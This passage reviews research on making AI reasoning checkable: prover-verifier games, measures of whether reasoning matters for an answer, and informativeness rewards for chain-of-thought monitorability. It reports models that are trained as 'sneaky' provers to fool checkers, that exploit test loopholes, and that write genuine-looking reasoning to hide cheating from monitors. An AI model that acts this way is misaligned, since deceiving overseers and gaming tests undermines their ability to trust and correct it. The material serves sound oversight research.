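The reading result applies to people who are short of time. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. Even before training, their verdicts were only slightly better than chance. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time or greater skill would have protected them. In the programming half of the experiment, the reward came from an automatic test, not human feedback, so that half shows what happens when a model trains against an imitation of how people check programs. Both models were small, and evaluators could give only a verdict and a confidence level. More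 detailed feedback might have exposed more of the errors.

### Training against a weaker checker

A developer can try to make mistakes easier to find by training the checker on persuasive mistakes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

Researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were correct, but they became slower and less accurate as the model's training continued. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking would have been most useful.

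The alternative method involves a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, which scores them. Each round has four steps:

1. The researchers collect solutions from the prover, half of them correct and half wrong.
2. They train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, with the same kind of loss that developers use for reward models.
3. They train the prover by reinforcement learning on a separate set of problems. The prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for convincing solutions that are wrong.
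4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The reward in the third step depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for its batch. A correct solution that scores 0.8 above average gives the helpful prover a reward of +0.8, and a wrong one gives it −0.8. The sneaky prover gets the opposite rewards. Either prover gets −1 for a solution that scores below average, so correctness affects the reward only when a solution is more convincing than average.

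The sneaky prover searches for errors that the verifier misses, and those errors become training examples for the next verifier. Here the researchers deliberately produce and label the kind of persuasive mistakes that Wen and colleagues found as an unintended result of training.

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and it was substantially more accurate. But it was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

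The contractors did worse with the sneaky prover. Its errors became subtler, and the share of its solutions that they judged correctly fell from round to round. Unlike the verifier, the contractors had not trained on such solutions. This result comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues consider potentially flawed, but it suggests that the method is better at helping people check a helpful model than at protecting them from a deceptive one. When they instead trained the prover without roles, simply to maximise the verifier's score, the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly across rounds, though this evidence also comes from a flawed pilot.

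The method worked when the verifier was smaller than the prover and its pretraining had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth as much computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier's share was a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. A very weak verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

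The experiment used only school mathematics problems, which are easy and standardised, and every problem had a known answer. The method still needs testing on problems whose answers nobody knows in advance, where people would most need help.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A solution can be easy to check without showing how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures these two properties of a chain of thought separately.

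Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests whether the answer depends on the text. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and calculate how probable the model's eventual answer is at that point. If $p_k$ is this probability after $k$ tokens and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens, then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. Suppose the complete reasoning gives the answer a probability of 0.9. If the probability is 0.9 throughout, CIR is zero, and the answer was in effect settled before the model began to write. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the text and 0.9 from then on, each token in the first half contributes 0.531 bits and CIR is about 0.27.

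Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could reach an answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow what remains, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they differ. Suppose the question asks how many apples are left when someone takes 9 from 23. "Subtract the smaller number from the larger" scores 0 because the model can reach 14 only if it also sees the question. Reasoning that includes the numbers scores 1 because the model can reach 14 either way.

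Reasoning can score 1 on SR with steps missing, or by repeating the question so that the checking model solves the problem itself. But the instruction about apples scores 0, even though a person who has the question could follow it.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time, and rewarded only the final answer. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved. In an extreme case with another model, the reasoning for a number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt that is readable but contains nothing to check.

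This is probably because many of these puzzles don't require written reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended low, models trained to answer directly were about 5 percentage points more accurate than models trained with reasoning. On tasks where either measure ended high, the models trained with reasoning were 18 points more accurate. A reward for correct answers therefore seems to preserve useful reasoning mainly where earning the reward requires it.

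This also explains why the decline is not universal. Both measures reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On difficult competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. SR also generally improved in a model with 7 billion parameters, but it ended low on most tasks in one with 1.5 billion. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise reports that training on checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, even when monitorability is not rewarded. It found larger gains from medium-difficulty problems than from very hard ones, and possibly smaller gains when training allowed longer texts.

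### Two ways to restore useful reasoning

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The simpler one adds a little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, they had OpenAI's o3-mini write explanations clear enough to teach a student. They fine-tuned the model on these explanations without the final answers, then trained it on outcomes as before.

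| Explanations used beforehand | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30 per cent without explanations to between 50 and 63 per cent with the larger sets. The model could evidently benefit from step-by-step work on these puzzles but seldom produced it unaided, so reinforcement learning had little of it to reinforce. People contributed little directly. They chose the tasks and wrote the instruction to teach, and another model wrote the text.

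The other remedy adds one of the measures to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

To save computation, the researchers estimated CIR by cutting the text at each tenth of its length. With $\alpha$ or $\beta$ set to 1, rewarding either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. The models also wrote more concrete steps and calculations, but their language was less varied.

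A model can easily cheat an SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues rescored the texts after removing any restatement of the question. The gains remained. On tasks that the model almost never solved, the added rewards did not reliably improve accuracy, because these rewards contain no information about the solution. The evidence that accuracy is maintained is weaker for SR than for CIR, because the cost of the checking model kept the researchers from repeating the SR runs.

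### Rewarding informative reasoning

In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Bakker and Anwar develop a reward that measures how much a model's reasoning reveals about its output beyond what the prompt reveals. The reward needs neither stored explanations nor a separate checking model. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues introduced it in February 2026 in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*.

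For each prompt, the model makes $n$ attempts. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that it gives to the output of attempt $i$ after the reasoning of attempt $k$. The reward for attempt $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar{p}_i}, \qquad \bar{p}_i = \frac{p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in}}{n}$$

where $L_i$ is the length of the output. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a multiple-choice question. One attempt ends in "B", a single token with a probability of 0.9 after that attempt's own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning of each of the other three. The average probability is 0.3, so the reward is $\log_2(0.9/0.3) = 1.58$ bits. If "B" had a probability of 0.9 after all four, the reward would be zero. When every attempt leads to the same answer, then, the reward gives the model no reason to explain itself well.

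Anwar and colleagues prove that a model's reasoning can help a monitor predict a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats, only if the reasoning carries some information about the output. They also show that this is not enough, because the information may concern some other aspect of the output, or the monitor may be unable to interpret it. Reasoning written in a code that only the model can interpret could still earn the full reward.

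They tested the reward on three tasks with deliberate loopholes. In programming, the model could write code that worked only for two visible tests. In mathematics, any negative number counted as correct. In translating theorems into a formal language, the model could pass the check with a trivial statement if the syntax was valid. On the last two tasks, the model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then exploit the loophole, even when nothing rewarded or penalised the reasoning. Adding a reward for satisfying a monitor made the concealment worse. When the researchers also rewarded informativeness, the programming model stopped cheating, the mathematics model never started and the translation model cheated less.

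A language model scored the final reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which means how completely the text explains the route to the answer. Legibility was at least 3.9 under every reward, but coverage varied widely:

| Reward | Coverage: programming | Coverage: mathematics | Coverage: translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
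| Task, monitor and informativeness | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Text could therefore be almost perfectly readable and still leave out most of what mattered. The mathematics column also shows a weakness in the coverage score, since a full and convincing cover story can apparently score about as well as an honest account. The model scored 3.27 with the monitor's reward alone, almost as high as with the informativeness reward, even though it was learning to mislead the monitor.

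Anwar and colleagues also looked for cheating on the new reward, since a model could make its output predictable by copying the answer into its reasoning. When they told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8 to 55.1 per cent. But a judging model flagged an explicit attempt to exploit the grader in only about 1 per cent of texts, and the extra copies made little difference to the average reward. Copying works poorly because the reasoning in the other attempts may make the same answer just as predictable.

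### Repairing reasoning that has become uninformative

The October version adds a focus on the least informative attempts, giving no extra credit to those already in the top quarter. It also adds a penalty when the model changes which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. This penalty discourages a private code by making it harder for familiar words to acquire new meanings. The Facebook researchers used a similar safeguard in 2017 when they froze one of their two negotiating models.

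In one test, Bakker and Anwar first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning. On difficult science questions, its monitorability score, the geometric mean of coverage and legibility, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training with their reward recovered 56 per cent of that loss and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which the training did not include, it recovered 24 per cent of the loss and kept 73 per cent of the reduction. The original losses were modest, so the gains in score were small.

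A harder test started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it from a monitor.

| Model | Programs that cheat | Programs that work | Cheating programs that the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informativeness reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Informativeness reward with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

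Training with the reward alone produced the least cheating, but about 69 per cent of the resulting programs neither cheated nor worked. With the penalty, that share was about 25 per cent. The monitor still missed more than three-fifths of the remaining cheating.

Training can produce such improvements in two ways. The model may keep cheating but disclose it, which Bakker and Anwar call revelation, or it may switch to different reasoning and behaviour, which they call replacement. The reward doesn't favour either. In this test, cheating became rarer and easier to detect, so both may have occurred.

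The reward also improved results for models whose reasoning had not been degraded, including predictions of unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks. However, a language model produced the monitorability scores, and the monitor was also a model. Nobody has shown that people judge the resulting outputs more accurately, which is the kind of evidence Kirchner and colleagues sought with their contractors. The underlying theory covers only properties of a model's output, so it may not apply to a monitor that looks for something about the model itself, such as whether the model knows it is being tested.

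### What readability costs

The measured effect on accuracy ranges from a clear loss to a gain. Kirchner and colleagues found a loss on school mathematics, and DeepSeek's language-consistency reward slightly lowered coding scores. Yu and colleagues found no lasting loss from their added rewards and a large gain from example explanations. After training with the informativeness reward, GPT-OSS-120B answered 81.6 per cent of science questions correctly with an ordinary prompt, compared with 91.4 per cent for a control model trained on the task reward. When prompts described the grading, the model trained for informativeness answered at least 90 per cent correctly, so the reward may not have caused the gap.

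The pattern makes sense if the drawback of writing out clear steps depends on whether the model needs them. The steps can help a model solve a problem that it has to work through, but they are extra work when it already knows the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, so clear steps also tend to take more computing time.

A small loss of accuracy can be worthwhile if people act only on answers they have checked. Suppose one model is right 95 per cent of the time, but its work is so hard to follow that people accept only 60 per cent of its correct answers, along with 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they accept 57 correct and 2 wrong. A second model is right only 90 per cent of the time, but its work is easier to follow, and people accept 90 per cent of its correct answers and 10 per cent of its wrong ones.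 They accept 81 correct answers and 1 wrong one, so the less accurate model is more useful. This advantage disappears if a program can check every answer.

Rewarding reasoning for how it looks can also make it less faithful. *CoT Monitoring* uses "monitorability tax" for what developers may have to give up by not putting strong training pressure on the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues suggest reducing the drawbacks of readability by having one model reason freely and another turn the result into a solution that people can check. A reader could then verify the answer without following the original reasoning. But the rewritten solution need not show how the first model reached its answer, so it would do little to help someone investigate why a model had misbehaved.
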